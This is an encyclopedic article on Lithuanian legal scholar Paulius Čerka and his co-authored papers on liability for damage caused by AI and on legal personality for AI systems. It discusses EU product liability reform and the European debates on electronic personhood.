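# Paulius Čerka: Lithuanian lawyer and legal scholar of liability for artificial intelligence

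## Čerka's career, co-authors and route to writing about AI

Paulius Čerka is a Lithuanian attorney and an associate professor of private law (the law that governs dealings between people and companies) at Vytautas Magnus University in Kaunas. Čerka is known abroad for two articles about artificial intelligence (AI), written with fellow attorneys Jurgita Grigienė and Gintarė Sirbikytė for the journal *Computer Law and Security Review*. *Liability for damages caused by artificial intelligence* (2015) is about who has to pay when an AI system causes harm. *Is it possible to grant legal personality to artificial intelligence software systems?* (2017) is about whether such a system could hold rights and duties of its own.

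Language and venue probably explain much of that reach. Čerka's earlier work on company law appeared in Lithuanian, whereas the AI articles are in English, in a journal that the large citation databases index. Timing also helped. The three authors acknowledged in 2017 that other scholars had already written about legal personality for machines, but they thought the question had only recently begun to get proper attention.

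The publisher lists 72 works that cite the 2017 article. Several appeared in *Government Information Quarterly*, a journal about how states use information technology, and the citing passages the publisher reproduces have little to do with law. *Harnessing the Potential of Artificial Intelligence to Foster Citizens' Satisfaction* (2022), a study of India, cites the article for the claim that AI services carry risks. *Orchestrating artificial intelligence for urban sustainability* (2022) cites it for the claim that AI systems can draw conclusions about specific situations. The count is therefore better evidence that people came across the article than that they accepted its legal reasoning. Private lawyers took at least some notice of the earlier article by Čerka and colleagues, since a website on private-law theory reposted its abstract.

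### University and bar

Paulius Čerka received a doctorate in 2006 and is currently a *docentas* at Vytautas Magnus University, according to the university's staff record, *Čerka, Paulius*. Čerka works in the Department of Private Law in the Faculty of Law. Lithuanian universities usually translate *docentas* as "associate professor". The rank is above lecturer and below full professor, and its holders normally have a doctorate.

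In 2020 Čerka was also one of fifteen scientific editors of the university's law journal, Teisės apžvalga (Law Review). That year the journal published a special issue on the history of law at the university, *Teisė ir Vytauto Didžiojo universitetas*. Five of the editors came from Vytautas Magnus University and ten from universities abroad, including Texas Tech, Luxembourg and Barcelona. They belonged to the editorial board, whose members share in peer review. Two reviewers normally read each submission without knowing who wrote it. The first, usually a board member, checks it against the journal's formal requirements, and the second is a scholar or practitioner who knows the subject. The list of editors does not show which submissions Čerka handled or how long Čerka held the position.

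Alongside the university post, Čerka practises law at the firm Čerka and Partners. The Lithuanian word for the profession is *advokatas*, translated into English as "advocate" or "attorney". Lithuania's parliament, the Seimas (2004), defined an advocate's services in the Law on the Bar as paid legal advice, the drafting of legal documents, and representation and defence in legal proceedings. Lithuania does not divide the profession as England does between solicitors, who mostly advise clients, and barristers, who mostly argue in court, so an *advokatas* does both.

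Under the law as last amended by the Seimas in 2021, an applicant to become an advocate needs a bachelor's and a master's degree in law, or a single-cycle university degree. The applicant must also have worked for five years in the legal profession or two years as an assistant advocate, and then pass an examination. People with a doctorate in law may take a narrower examination, on running a practice and professional ethics, instead of the full one. The Lithuanian Bar Association decides on admission, and the new advocate swears an oath. These examination rules do not cover anyone who applied before January 2018. Čerka was an attorney by 2017, so he was admitted under an earlier version of the law, perhaps on different terms.

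An advocate in Lithuania must also carry professional liability insurance of at least €29,000 for each insured event. The policy must cover harm done by the advocate's assistants and employees as well as by the advocate. If the payout falls short, the advocate who caused the damage owes the rest.

### Before AI: the liability of company directors

Čerka was writing about liability well before turning to AI. In 2002, four years before earning a doctorate, Čerka published *Whether director's duty of care principles and standards established in western law...* in the *International Journal of Baltic Law*, which Vytautas Magnus University's law school produced jointly with the Florida Coastal School of Law. The article deals with company directors' duty to take proper care when making decisions for the company. Lithuanian courts had decided few cases on the point by then. Čerka planned to find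 out how far Lithuanian law resembled western systems, then use the similarities as persuasive arguments for interpreting the Lithuanian rules.

Čerka found the basic standards of the two systems similar. Both apply an objective test, whether the director acted as a reasonable person would have, and a subjective one, whether the director acted in good faith. The systems differ on the business judgment rule, a doctrine that judges developed, most famously in the United States. Under that rule, a court will generally not second-guess a business decision that turned out badly if the directors informed themselves and acted honestly. Čerka argued that similar wording in the Lithuanian Companies Act resembled the rule only superficially, because the Lithuanian exemptions came purely from statute and the Act put the burden on directors to prove that they had taken due care.

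The burden of proof can decide whether directors are held liable. Suppose a company loses money on a new factory and nobody kept good notes of the board meetings that approved it. The missing notes will tend to protect the directors if the company has to prove carelessness, but can ruin them if they have to prove they took care. Čerka thought Lithuanian courts and legal scholars should fill the gaps in the statute in a way that shields directors from harsh liability.

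Čerka may well have written *Bendrovės valdymo organų atsakomybės ribos* (roughly, "The limits of the liability of a company's management bodies"), a doctoral dissertation that Vytautas Magnus University accepted in 2006, but nothing confirms this. The dissertation examines the tension between shareholders, who want to protect their investment, and managers, who want freedom to use their powers, and it analyses the business judgment rule in detail. The year and subject both fit Čerka, but the catalogue entry names no author, Grigienė also took a doctorate in 2006, and Čerka's staff record does not identify the university that awarded the degree.

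Čerka's work on company directors may have led him to AI, though this is inferred from the subjects and he is not known to have said so. A company is a legal person that can act only through human beings, and the law on directors determines who bears the loss when a decision made on someone else's behalf goes wrong. A lawyer who had spent years on that problem would find much of it familiar when software made the decision.

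### The co-authors

Grigienė's career closely parallels Čerka's. According to the Vytautas Magnus University staff record *Grigienė, Jurgita*, Grigienė also received a doctorate in 2006, and became an associate professor (*docentė*, the feminine form of *docentas*) in 2010. When the 2017 article came out, Grigienė belonged to the same Department of Private Law as Čerka and was an attorney in Čerka's firm. Grigienė was also the article's corresponding author, who handles communication with the journal and readers. That role is administrative and doesn't establish who contributed which ideas, but it is a reason to be careful about treating the articles as Čerka's work with two helpers.

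Sirbikytė was an attorney in the firm too, and the author's note mentions no university post. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, had registered Sirbikytė as a European lawyer. At the time, that status allowed lawyers qualified in another European country to practise in England and Wales under their home country's professional title.

All three authors worked at the same law firm, and two of them also worked in the same university department. This probably explains how they came to collaborate, although none of them is known to have described it. The articles come from practising lawyers, with no computer scientist among the authors. Where the second article agrees with the first, it doesn't provide independent confirmation, because the same small team wrote both.

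### Why AI

The three gave reasons in print for writing about AI. No personal account of how they came to the subject has been found, and it is not known whether a case at the firm prompted their interest.

In 2015 Čerka and colleagues started from the difference between AI and ordinary software. They described an AI system as one that stores its experience and learns from it, so it may act differently in the same situation depending on what it has done before. They argued that this capacity to learn and decide independently creates the conditions for damage. Somebody would have to compensate the victims, but no legislature had yet made rules specifically for AI, so lawyers had to work with existing law. This gave a practising lawyer reason to take up the subject, since a client may bring such a case before any statute covers it.

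By 2017 they had more reasons to write about AI. In the introduction to their 2017 article, they list products in use or under development, including Google's self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots and digital assistants such as Siri, and note that incidents were growing more common as the technology spread. They also mention debates in universities and politics about the legal status of AI, and the fear that badly managed AI could threaten human existence. They cite Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who thought machine intelligence would become a major concern within a few decades.

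Čerka and his co-authors supported the point about incidents with three examples, which are weaker than their argument needs. Google's cars had had 11 accidents in 1.7 million miles. Speech-recognition software could contribute to car crashes. A robot nurse that reminds patients to take their medicine, without making sure they take it, could let a patient die. Only the first example describes events that had happened, and the number of accidents does not show who caused them, since a human driver who ran into the back of a Google car would add to the total just as a software mistake would. The robot nurse would fail while doing exactly what its makers had built it to do, which points to poor design more than to independent choice.

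Čerka and his co-authors still had a practical reason to write. Products that could act to some extent without direct human control were already operating near people they could hurt, and a court hearing an injured person's claim cannot wait for a new statute. But in the same introduction they went further and wrote that such systems "act like entities", a claim that a list of accidents poorly supports. It is unclear whether Čerka has returned to the subject since 2017.

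### The legal vocabulary

Both articles rest on a few private-law ideas, which a bakery's delivery van can illustrate. Suppose the driver glances at a phone and hits a parked car. Liability for damages is the legal duty to compensate the car's owner for the repair bill. It ordinarily depends on fault, so the owner has to show that the driver failed to take reasonable care, for example by looking at a phone while driving. The owner may prefer to claim from the bakery, which has more money. Vicarious liability allows this because it makes an employer liable for harm that an employee does in the course of the job, even if the employer chose the driver carefully and had banned phones in the van. Now suppose that the driver was paying attention but the brakes failed because of a factory defect. Under strict liability the manufacturer has to pay even if nobody proves that it was careless, though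 the owner must still show that the brakes were defective and that the defect caused the crash. The driver, the bakery and the manufacturer can all owe money because each has legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties. Human beings have it from birth, while a company has it because the law grants it. The bakery can therefore own the van, sign contracts and be sued. The van has no legal personality, so it cannot be sued and owns nothing with which to pay. AI systems were in the same position when the three lawyers took up the subject. The lawyers wrote in the 2017 article that no legal system had recognised an AI system as a "subject of law", the legal term for anyone or anything that has legal personality.

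## The 2015 article: who pays when AI causes damage

An AI system that cannot own anything cannot pay for the damage it causes, so anyone it harms has to claim from somebody else. In the 2015 article, Čerka and colleagues argue that this should be the person who uses the system, because AI is legally a tool, a view they call AI-as-Tool. This is a reasonable starting point, and it may still matter in cases that newer legislation does not cover. But the treaty provision they take it from is about contracts rather than accidents, and the comparison with a tool is hard to reconcile with their own account of what makes AI different.

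### From a machine that learns to a person who pays

Čerka and colleagues start their argument from AI's ability to learn from experience. They add that such systems have goals and may do damage while pursuing them. For example, a delivery robot that aims for speed might learn to cut a corner because it saves four seconds, though nobody told it to, and one day hit someone standing there.

AI is not a subject of law, so it cannot owe compensation. The three lawyers conclude that existing law has to identify a person who does. This was a defensible plan. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report for the European Commission, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found that national rules already gave victims at least basic protection, although AI's self-learning and complexity could make some deserving claims harder to win.

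Even if only a human being or a company can pay, it doesn't follow that somebody must. When a storm blows a healthy tree onto a parked car, the car's owner usually bears the loss because nobody was careless. A court could treat a robot's unforeseeable behaviour the same way. The authors therefore need AI-as-Tool to justify moving the loss from the victim to whoever uses the AI.

### What article 12 covers

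Čerka and his colleagues draw the rule from article 12 of the *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts*, a 2005 treaty drafted by the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). They read article 12 as making a person ultimately responsible for any message generated by a computer that was programmed on that person's behalf. They think this fits a general rule that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results, "since the tool has no independent volition of its own".

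Article 12 itself protects contracts that automated systems make with people or with each other, but it contains no rule about responsibility. A court may not refuse to enforce such a contract solely because no human reviewed each step. For example, if a wholesaler's software orders 500 tyres from a foreign supplier's software, the wholesaler can't escape the contract solely because no employee reviewed the order.

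The sentence about responsibility for messages comes from the UNCITRAL secretariat's explanatory note to the Convention. In it, the secretariat also warned against reading article 12 as giving computers rights and duties, which supports the 2015 article's premise that AI is not a subject of law. But the note is guidance on reading the treaty and doesn't bind the states that join it.

Neither text deals with accidents. The Convention covers communications about contracts between parties in different countries, except contracts made for personal or household purposes. In a later paper, UNCITRAL cited articles 12 and 14 as its recognition of automated contracting, the use of automated systems to form or perform contracts. UNCITRAL (2026) also lists a 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting among its texts on electronic commerce.

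In the tyre case, the dispute is over whose promise the message was, so attributing it to the wholesaler more or less settles the matter. The rule about messages is less useful after an accident, because it can identify a defendant without establishing that the defendant has to pay. Even if a court treats a robot's swerve as the company's own act, the company owes nothing under ordinary fault rules if it took reasonable care.

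I would therefore read article 12 as an analogy.

The authors turn to article 12 only "in the absence of direct legal regulation of AI", and lawyers often fill a gap by borrowing a rule from a related area. Čerka had done something similar in 2002, when he used western company law as a persuasive argument about Lithuanian directors. Read this way, the argument rests mainly on the general rule about tools, and article 12 shows only that the drafters of a trade treaty accepted a similar rule in their own field.

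The two rules may also make different people responsible. A wholesaler that commissions its own ordering software is both the user and the person on whose behalf it was programmed. But a robot manufacturer programs thousands of identical machines for sale to anyone. The rule about messages could then make the manufacturer responsible, while the rule about tools makes the business that sends the robot out responsible.

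### A tool that makes decisions

Čerka and colleagues say AI can "act independently and make individual decisions", but they justify the tool rule by saying that tools have no volition. If AI decides things for itself, that justification seems to fail.

Their best answer is probably that volition in the legal sense differs from the ability to choose between actions. Animals are a useful comparison, though not one found in their abstract. A dog learns, and nobody can fully predict it, but many legal systems make its keeper pay when it bites someone. The keeper chose to have the dog and is better placed than a stranger to control it. The same reasoning works for a robot, and it doesn't require treating the robot as a simple tool.

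Čerka and his co-authors conclude that vicarious and strict liability apply to AI "in some cases". They do not specify in the abstract which cases fall under which, but the ordinary rules suggest where each would apply.

Vicarious liability suits AI that does work an employee might otherwise have done. Ampovska (2024), in *European Union civil liability frameworks in the age of artificial intelligence*, describes an auxiliary who carries out a principal's order and harms a third party. The principal must control the auxiliary's conduct or have the right to do so. AI can take the auxiliary's place, though imperfectly. An employer is normally liable for an employee's wrongful act, but a robot has no legal duties to breach, so a court would have to ask whether, say, a human courier who moved as the robot did would have been careless. The court would also be treating the robot as something like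 an employee, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a tool.

Strict liability avoids that problem. As Ampovska explains, the usual justification is that the law lets people use dangerous things for their own purposes on condition that they pay for any harm that results. Germany and Austria limit this liability to dangers listed in their statutes. The Czech Republic and Estonia, among others, have a general clause that courts can apply to new technology. Lithuanian law has a comparable rule for a "source of greater danger" (*didesnio pavojaus šaltinis*), such as a motor vehicle.

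Not all AI is dangerous enough to justify strict liability. A self-driving lorry probably is, a spam filter surely isn't, and a slow delivery robot falls somewhere in between. Still, I think strict liability is the article's strongest position, because the unpredictability that weakens the comparison with a tool is a good reason to treat a machine as a source of risk.

### A delivery robot and a broken cello

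Suppose a grocery chain in Kaunas buys a delivery robot. The robot cuts a corner, as it learned to do on earlier trips, and knocks over a cello that a passer-by is carrying. The damage comes to €10,000. The passer-by has no contract with the chain or the manufacturer.

| Basis of the claim | Who pays | What the passer-by must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Whoever was careless, perhaps the chain or the manufacturer | The damage, the careless conduct and the causal link |
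| Vicarious liability | The chain | The damage, its cause, and wrongful conduct by an employee at work (or, by analogy, by the robot) |
| Strict liability for a source of greater danger | The chain, as operator | The damage, that the robot counts as such a source, and that it caused the damage |
| Product liability | The manufacturer, or sometimes an importer or other supplier | The damage, a defect and the causal link |

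A fault claim is fairly easy if the chain ignored three near misses at the same corner, but the passer-by may have to bear the whole €10,000 if the chain tested and monitored the robot properly. The burden of proof can decide the case, as it did for the company directors in Čerka's earlier work. Claimants in most EU countries have to prove fault, but Ampovska notes that Croatian law presumes it. The Lithuanian Civil Code also presumes fault, so the chain would have to show that it was not at fault, though the passer-by would still have to prove unlawful conduct.

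Vicarious liability works best when a person is controlling the robot. If an employee was steering it remotely while reading messages, the chain pays even if it trained that employee well. If the robot was steering itself, the chain is vicariously liable only if the court accepts the analogy with a courier. Under strict liability the chain's precautions make no difference, so the parties would mostly argue about whether a small robot moving at walking pace is a source of greater danger.

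Under product liability, the collision alone doesn't prove a defect. Šustek and Šolc (2025), in *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, argue that defects in AI are difficult to define and even harder to prove. They are writing about hospitals, but a passer-by hit by a robot would face much the same difficulty. The passer-by would have to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a robot can meet that standard and still hit someone occasionally.

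### The revised Product Liability Directive

EU product liability law has changed considerably since 2015. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and, as the law firm Covington (2025) points out, covers property damage of any amount.

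According to the explanatory memorandum to Lithuania's bill, the Lithuanian Government's *Lietuvos Respublikos civilinio kodekso šeštosios knygos III dalies XXII skyriaus ketvirtojo skirsnio*, the existing Lithuanian rules on product liability apply only to products acquired for consumer use. The chain bought its robot for business, so the cellist, as a passer-by, would probably have no product-liability claim under those rules. Under the bill, any natural person can claim.

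These rules exclude property that its owner uses only for work. An amateur could recover €10,000 for the cello, but an orchestral player who never uses it outside work would have to rely on general liability law. Other people's share of the blame does not reduce what the manufacturer owes, but the victim's own fault can. If a court found the passer-by one-fifth to blame, the award might fall to €8,000.

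The bill also makes defects easier to prove. The passer-by could ask the court to order disclosure of the robot's records, and the court would presume a defect if the manufacturer refused. Once the passer-by had established a defect, the court would presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. But when the directive was still a proposal, Rimkutė (2024) objected in *Shaping Civil Liability in the Digital Age* that claimants could request evidence only after suing for damages. A passer-by unsure whether the robot was defective would therefore have to pay the court fees for a full claim before seeing the robot's records.

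Manufacturers can generally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The manufacturer of a learning robot could therefore argue that the robot learned the harmful behaviour later. But the Lithuanian Government notes that this defence has exceptions, that a product's capacity to keep learning is relevant to whether it is defective, and that a manufacturer able to supply software updates still counts as controlling the product. So learning after sale doesn't automatically free the manufacturer from liability. This approach resembles AI-as-Tool, although it makes the manufacturer liable rather than the user.

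Lithuania has little freedom to vary these rules, because member states may not adopt stricter or milder ones unless the directive allows it. Under the draft in the Lithuanian Government's *Direktyvos (ES) 2024/2853 ir nacionalinių teisės aktų ir jų projektų atitikties lentelė*, a table that matches the directive to Lithuanian law, the new rules take effect on 9 December 2026. The old rules continue to govern products marketed up to 8 December, so two identical robots could fall under different rules for years.

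On 10 June, Balčiūnaitė (2026) reported in *Seime skinasi kelią nauja tvarka dėl atsakomybės už nekokybiškus gaminius* that the bill was making its way through the Seimas, and described what victims "would" be able to claim. A second report by Balčiūnaitė, in *Seimas*, describes what they "will" be able to claim, so parliament has probably passed the bill.

There is no evidence that the 2015 article influenced any of this. The Lithuanian memorandum traces the reform to the European Commission's 2018 evaluation of the old directive and to later consultations. According to the Lithuanian Ministry of Justice's *Dėl įstatymo projekto teikimo* (2026), the ministry sent the draft bill to Čerka's faculty, the law faculty at Vytautas Magnus University, among others, and the faculty returned no comments by the deadline.

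### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The revised directive gives little help to a passer-by who wants to sue the grocery chain, since the chain neither made nor supplied the robot. In September 2022, the European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped with such claims. As Rimkutė explains, it covered fault-based claims against professional users and consumers as well as manufacturers. It would have left national definitions of fault largely unchanged and made evidence easier to obtain.

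Its main device was a presumption about causation. Suppose the chain carelessly skipped a safety check that the robot's instructions required. The passer-by would have to show that the robot's turn broke the cello, which is easy, and that the missed check caused the turn, which may be nearly impossible with an opaque system. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed that the missed check caused the turn if that was reasonably likely, and the chain could have tried to rebut this.

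Even under the proposal, the passer-by would still have needed to prove fault, and the duty to disclose evidence applied only to "high-risk" AI. Rimkutė objected that this category left out self-driving transport, so a delivery robot might well have fallen outside it too. Rimkutė also warned that claimants who obtained evidence might not be able to understand the data without paying experts. In a €10,000 case, the experts' fees could use up much of the award.

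The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Šustek and Šolc call the withdrawal something of a setback, but they think courts can adapt existing liability law to AI without a new regime, which is broadly the approach Čerka and his co-authors took in 2015. *Nesutartinės atsakomybės už dirbtinį intelektą reglamentavimo ES aspektai* (2024), a Lithuanian article on EU rules for AI liability, is less optimistic. It concludes that the revised Product Liability Directive leaves the rules unclear for claims against anyone other than manufacturers and distributors, and that a single EU regulation would be the best solution but is unlikely because member states lack the political will. For now, national law governs the cellist's claim against the grocery chain, and in Lithuania the outcome could well depend on whether a court considers the robot a source of greater danger.

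## The 2017 article: could an AI system be a legal person

In 2015 Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė considered which human or company should be liable for what an AI system does. Two years later, in *Is it possible to grant legal personality to artificial intelligence software systems?*, they asked whether the system itself could be liable. They cautiously concluded that an AI system could be a subject of law, but only with rights and duties "strictly defined by legislators". They are probably right that legislatures could do this, since legislatures gave personality to companies long ago and some countries have extended it to temples and rivers. The article does less to show that any legislature should do the same for AI, and lawmakers who have since considered the question have mostly decided against it.

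### Five steps to a cautious yes

The three lawyers first define a system of artificial intelligence (SAI) by how it differs from ordinary software, because AI has no single accepted definition. An SAI learns, gathers experience and finds solutions independently of its developer's will, and so operates "autonomously rather than automatically". For example, a heating timer that comes on at the time someone set is automatic, while a controller that detects that the house is usually empty on Thursdays and stops heating it then is closer to an SAI.

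Nobody would want to sue that controller, so the definition seems too wide to settle much about legal personhood. "Independently of the developer's will" may mean only that the developer didn't choose a particular output, not that the machine has a will of its own. The article's examples of SAI technology even include expert systems, which traditionally apply rules that people wrote in advance.

The second step is to ask whether the law needs to recognise SAI as subjects. Čerka and his co-authors worry about systems that act in a person's best interests but against that person's wishes. For example, a self-driving car might take its owner to a hospital when the owner has chest pains and asks to go home. The law should cover what happens if the owner objects or the detour causes a crash. But a statute could permit the detour and hold the manufacturer liable for mistakes without making the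 car a legal person.

Čerka and his co-authors conclude from this step that recognition "would facilitate" the use of SAI in legal dealings. That is much weaker than showing that recognition is necessary. Convenience can be reason enough, as it was for companies, but then the disadvantages of recognition matter too.

Next, the authors test SAI against philosophical and legal ideas of what a subject is. One definition they consider, from the Oxford English Dictionary, equates subjectivity with consciousness of one's own perceived states. Companies are legal persons but would fail that test, so consciousness can't be a requirement for every kind of legal personality. In the fourth step, the authors therefore consider artificial subjects of law, of which companies are the main example.

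In the last step, the authors take the elements of personality that the law attributes to people and companies and apply them to SAI. They argue that the ability to have rights is not a sufficient test on its own, because it would make the list of legal subjects far too long or too short. Novelli (2022) separates the elements more finely in *AI and Legal Personhood*, a doctoral thesis on the same question. An entity may be able to benefit from rights, make legally valid transactions, or bear liability, and it can have one of these capacities without the others. For example, a four-year-old can own a house, but under Croatian law no child under seven is liable for damage.

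So calling an SAI a person wouldn't by itself ensure that a victim could collect compensation. The legislature would also have to make the SAI liable and make sure it had money. This matters because, under the article's conclusion, an SAI could have only the rights and obligations that legislators strictly define, and these need not have the same scope as those of other subjects of law. The abstract lists no particular right or duty and leaves their scope to further research.

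### Two chimpanzees and eleven accidents

The article cites an announcement of 20 April 2015 by the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American animal-rights organisation, to show that legal personality for non-humans had become a current issue. The organisation said that a Manhattan court had for the first time recognised two chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, as legal persons.

The announcement was premature. Justice Barbara Jaffe had ordered Stony Brook University, which used the chimpanzees in research, to justify holding them. The order was also titled a writ of habeas corpus, a remedy for people detained unlawfully, and the organisation took this as recognition that the chimpanzees were legal persons. Jaffe struck out the title the next day. In July 2015 she dismissed the case because she was bound by a higher New York court's ruling that a chimpanzee was not a legal person. So when the article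 appeared in October 2017, its example was a case in which a court had refused to recognise legal personality.

The higher court's reasoning helps Čerka and his co-authors more than the announcement did. The court stressed that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. An SAI might be able to, because a legislature could give it a fund and a duty to pay compensation from that fund, much as a company pays its debts. But lawmakers would have to set this up first, so the decision is again theirs.

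The other example is the 11 accidents involving Google's self-driving cars, about one per 155,000 miles. Without a comparable figure for human drivers, the rate doesn't show whether the cars were dangerous. Google said in 2015 that the mileage included manual driving by its staff and that the self-driving car had not caused any of the accidents.

Even if the cars had caused all 11 accidents, that would do very little to support legal personality. Faulty brakes cause accidents too, and the usual response is to sue whoever made or maintained them. The figure does show that partly autonomous machines were having collisions on public roads that somebody would have to pay for, which is a reason to have clear liability rules and perhaps compulsory insurance. Accidents would support personality if no human being or company could be made to pay for them, but the figure doesn't show whether any of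 the 11 were of that kind.

### From a tool to something more than an object

In 2015 the three lawyers treated AI as a tool, but in the introduction to their 2017 article they write that technologies based on learning systems "can no longer be treated as objects". A tool is an object, so the two positions conflict if both describe the same law at the same time.

The 2015 and 2017 articles may be consistent, because they are about different questions. The 2015 article is about what a court should do when someone brings a claim and no statute deals with AI, while the 2017 article is about what the law could become. In the later article, Čerka and his co-authors accept that no legal system had recognised SAI as legal subjects, and they conclude that legislators would have to define any rights and duties. Until a legislature acts, a court would still have to find a human being or a company to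 pay.

The sentence about objects fits this reading badly, though. It is in the present tense, and its stated reason is that these technologies can already make decisions independently. The same authors had described AI in much the same way in 2015 but still called it a tool. The sentence also comes before the analysis meant to test it.

On balance, the two conclusions differ because one concerns existing law and the other possible law, and the 2017 introduction overstates the case. The authors may also have changed their minds somewhat, at least about how far an AI system can be compared to a tool. If they had written that the law should perhaps stop treating such systems as ordinary objects, there would be little to reconcile.

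The sentence also seems to assume that whatever is not an object must be a subject. Filipova and Koroteev (2023), in *Future of the Artificial Intelligence*, suggest a category in between. They report that every national legal system treats AI as an object of law, and they would generally keep it that way. But they would treat some systems, depending on their function, as "electronic agents", a kind of quasi-subject. This would allow special rules for, say, software that negotiates contracts, while ordinary property law would still cover the heating controller.

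### How far the comparison with companies goes

Companies are the authors' best precedent. A company has no feelings, yet it can own property and owe money. In *Robot Rules* (2019), Turner similarly describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, and as a fiction that serves a society's aims. On this view, an AI system doesn't need to resemble a human being to qualify as a legal person.

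Dešić (2025), in *Legal Personhood for AI*, accepts that much but thinks the comparison fails elsewhere. If a company is only a construct of the legislator, the legislator could create an AI person too. But a company acts through human directors and employees, and the law attributes their decisions and actions to it. Some theories of the company treat this human group as essential, and Dešić considers them incompatible with legal personality for AI. On another theory, a subject can exist before the law recognises it, and Dešić thinks an AI that acted autonomously and set its own goals might then count as a subject.

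American company law has made it less certain that a company must involve humans. According to ECGI's *Personhood for AI Coming to a Jurisdiction Near You*, Wyoming passed a law in 2021 confirming that "algorithmically managed" businesses could form limited liability companies. Tennessee followed in 2022 with a law for organisations that run solely on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed transactions automatically. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that in some states a company with no members could own an autonomous system and so give it legal personality in practice.

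In all these arrangements the legal person is the company, which owns the software or runs on it. They still weaken the claim that human beings must make each of a legal person's decisions. They also call into question the need for a new category, since a developer who needs a separate legal entity for an AI system may be able to set up a company. Novelli answers that a dedicated company for every system would be expensive and inefficient, especially where the AI isn't running a business. That seems right for delivery robots, though it is less clear that registering every robot as a person would be cheaper.

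### A robot with its own money

Novelli makes a detailed case for legal personality. People who develop, make and use an AI system would pay into a fund belonging to the system. A public register would show how much money the fund held, and a certificate would describe the system's abilities and risks. A victim could then claim from the system itself, without proving that any particular person had been careless. The system might also earn money and add it to the fund.

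This could be an improvement for the passer-by whose cello a delivery robot broke. They could sue a single defendant without having to work out whether the grocery chain, the manufacturer or a supplier of faulty data was to blame. The contributors would also know roughly how much they could lose, which Novelli thinks would encourage investment.

Novelli would limit the scheme to highly autonomous systems that can do serious harm, and to accidents that nobody could reasonably have predicted. Ordinary liability would still apply to careless programming or misuse. But this limit brings back part of the problem the fund was meant to solve. As Novelli admits, somebody would still have to show that the machine alone, and not a human mistake, caused the accident, which may be difficult. If the robot's fund did not pay because the chain had skipped a safety check, the passer-by could again have to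 sue several parties.

The fund may also be too small. If the robot has €4,000 and the cello cost €10,000, the passer-by is €6,000 short, while the people who profit from the robot have protected everything else they own. Critics of AI personality fear that makers would use it as an empty shell in this way.

Novelli replies that courts could "pierce the corporate veil", as they do with companies, and make the people behind the robot pay. Regulators could also stop a system from doing things its fund doesn't cover. The second reply is better, because courts usually reserve veil-piercing for abuse, and an honest operator may have underestimated the cost of an accident. The right amount is also hard to set in advance, because the scheme is for systems that behave unpredictably. Novelli considers this one of the scheme's greatest practical difficulties, because too little money leaves victims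 unpaid and too much makes the system uneconomic.

If manufacturers share the cost of accidents with everyone else who pays into the fund, they also have less reason to prevent them. Novelli finds this objection fairly well-founded, but points out that car buyers want safe cars and that the law requires certified safety equipment. Buyers are a weaker safeguard for a delivery robot, because the chain buying it cares about price and speed, and the people it might hit have no say in the purchase.

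Dešić argues that the scheme is unnecessary because existing law can attribute any harm to the manufacturer or the user, and that neither should escape liability by blaming the AI's autonomy. Where proof is difficult, legislatures can presume fault or causation, extend strict liability, or require insurance paid for by the people who control the system. Croatian law already imposes strict liability for dangerous objects, and Dešić thinks self-driving vehicles would plainly count.

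The claim that there are no gaps is too strong if it means that every victim can already recover damages. Under ordinary fault rules, a careful user and a careful manufacturer might both owe nothing, and several of Dešić's remedies would require new legislation in some countries. But these remedies would fill the gap at least as well as legal personality. Both approaches need somebody to provide money in advance, and once compulsory insurance exists, the victim gains little from also being able to sue the robot. The added benefit of personality would go mainly to the contributors, whose losses would be capped. That cap may be worth having if liability is holding back a useful technology, but it would do more to encourage investment than to compensate victims.

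Legal personality also raises a problem of identity. It is unclear whether an AI system remains the same person after an update, as a company does when it changes its software, or which of a thousand copies owns the fund. Novelli would give each system a protected digital signature. Dešić answers that a register would have to document constant, perhaps daily, updates. Insuring a particular robot, or the business operating it, avoids most of these problems.

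### Electronic persons in Europe

In a resolution of 16 February 2017, eight months before the article appeared, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar idea. One of several options was to eventually give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. Parliament didn't grant this status, and it left open whether the robots would fit an existing legal category or need a new one.

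Even before the vote, according to Dešić, a 2016 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee had called the idea "neither useful nor appropriate" and preferred insurance combined with a compensation fund. In April 2018 more than 250 experts objected in an open letter. They argued that giving robots the status of natural persons would grant them human rights, and that company status presupposes human beings who run the company.

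The first of these objections does little to weaken the argument of Čerka and his co-authors. If an SAI has only the rights that legislators define, they can let it hold a bank account without giving it a right to dignity. The point about companies is more serious, because it raises the question of who would make decisions for the electronic person and answer for them.

The Commission's expert group on liability concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, since the law could and should attribute the harm to existing people and companies. Parliament changed course in October 2020 with a resolution on liability for AI, in which it said any reform should start by clarifying that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU then focused on product liability and the liability of human users.

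### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Legal personality for AI systems, which the article defended as a possibility, is still possible in principle. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that a state could give an AI system some kind of personality, and that other states would probably recognise it. It also notes proposals for a separate legal entity responsible for automated driving. But political support is scarce. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for expanding legal personality.

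The same 2025 paper also suggests that the reasons for considering AI personhood have changed since the European proposal of 2017, which was a pragmatic attempt to give victims somebody to claim from. The reasons now increasingly concern beings that might deserve fundamental rights for their own sake. Lawmakers could not freely withhold such rights, whereas Čerka and colleagues had left the whole list of rights to legislators.

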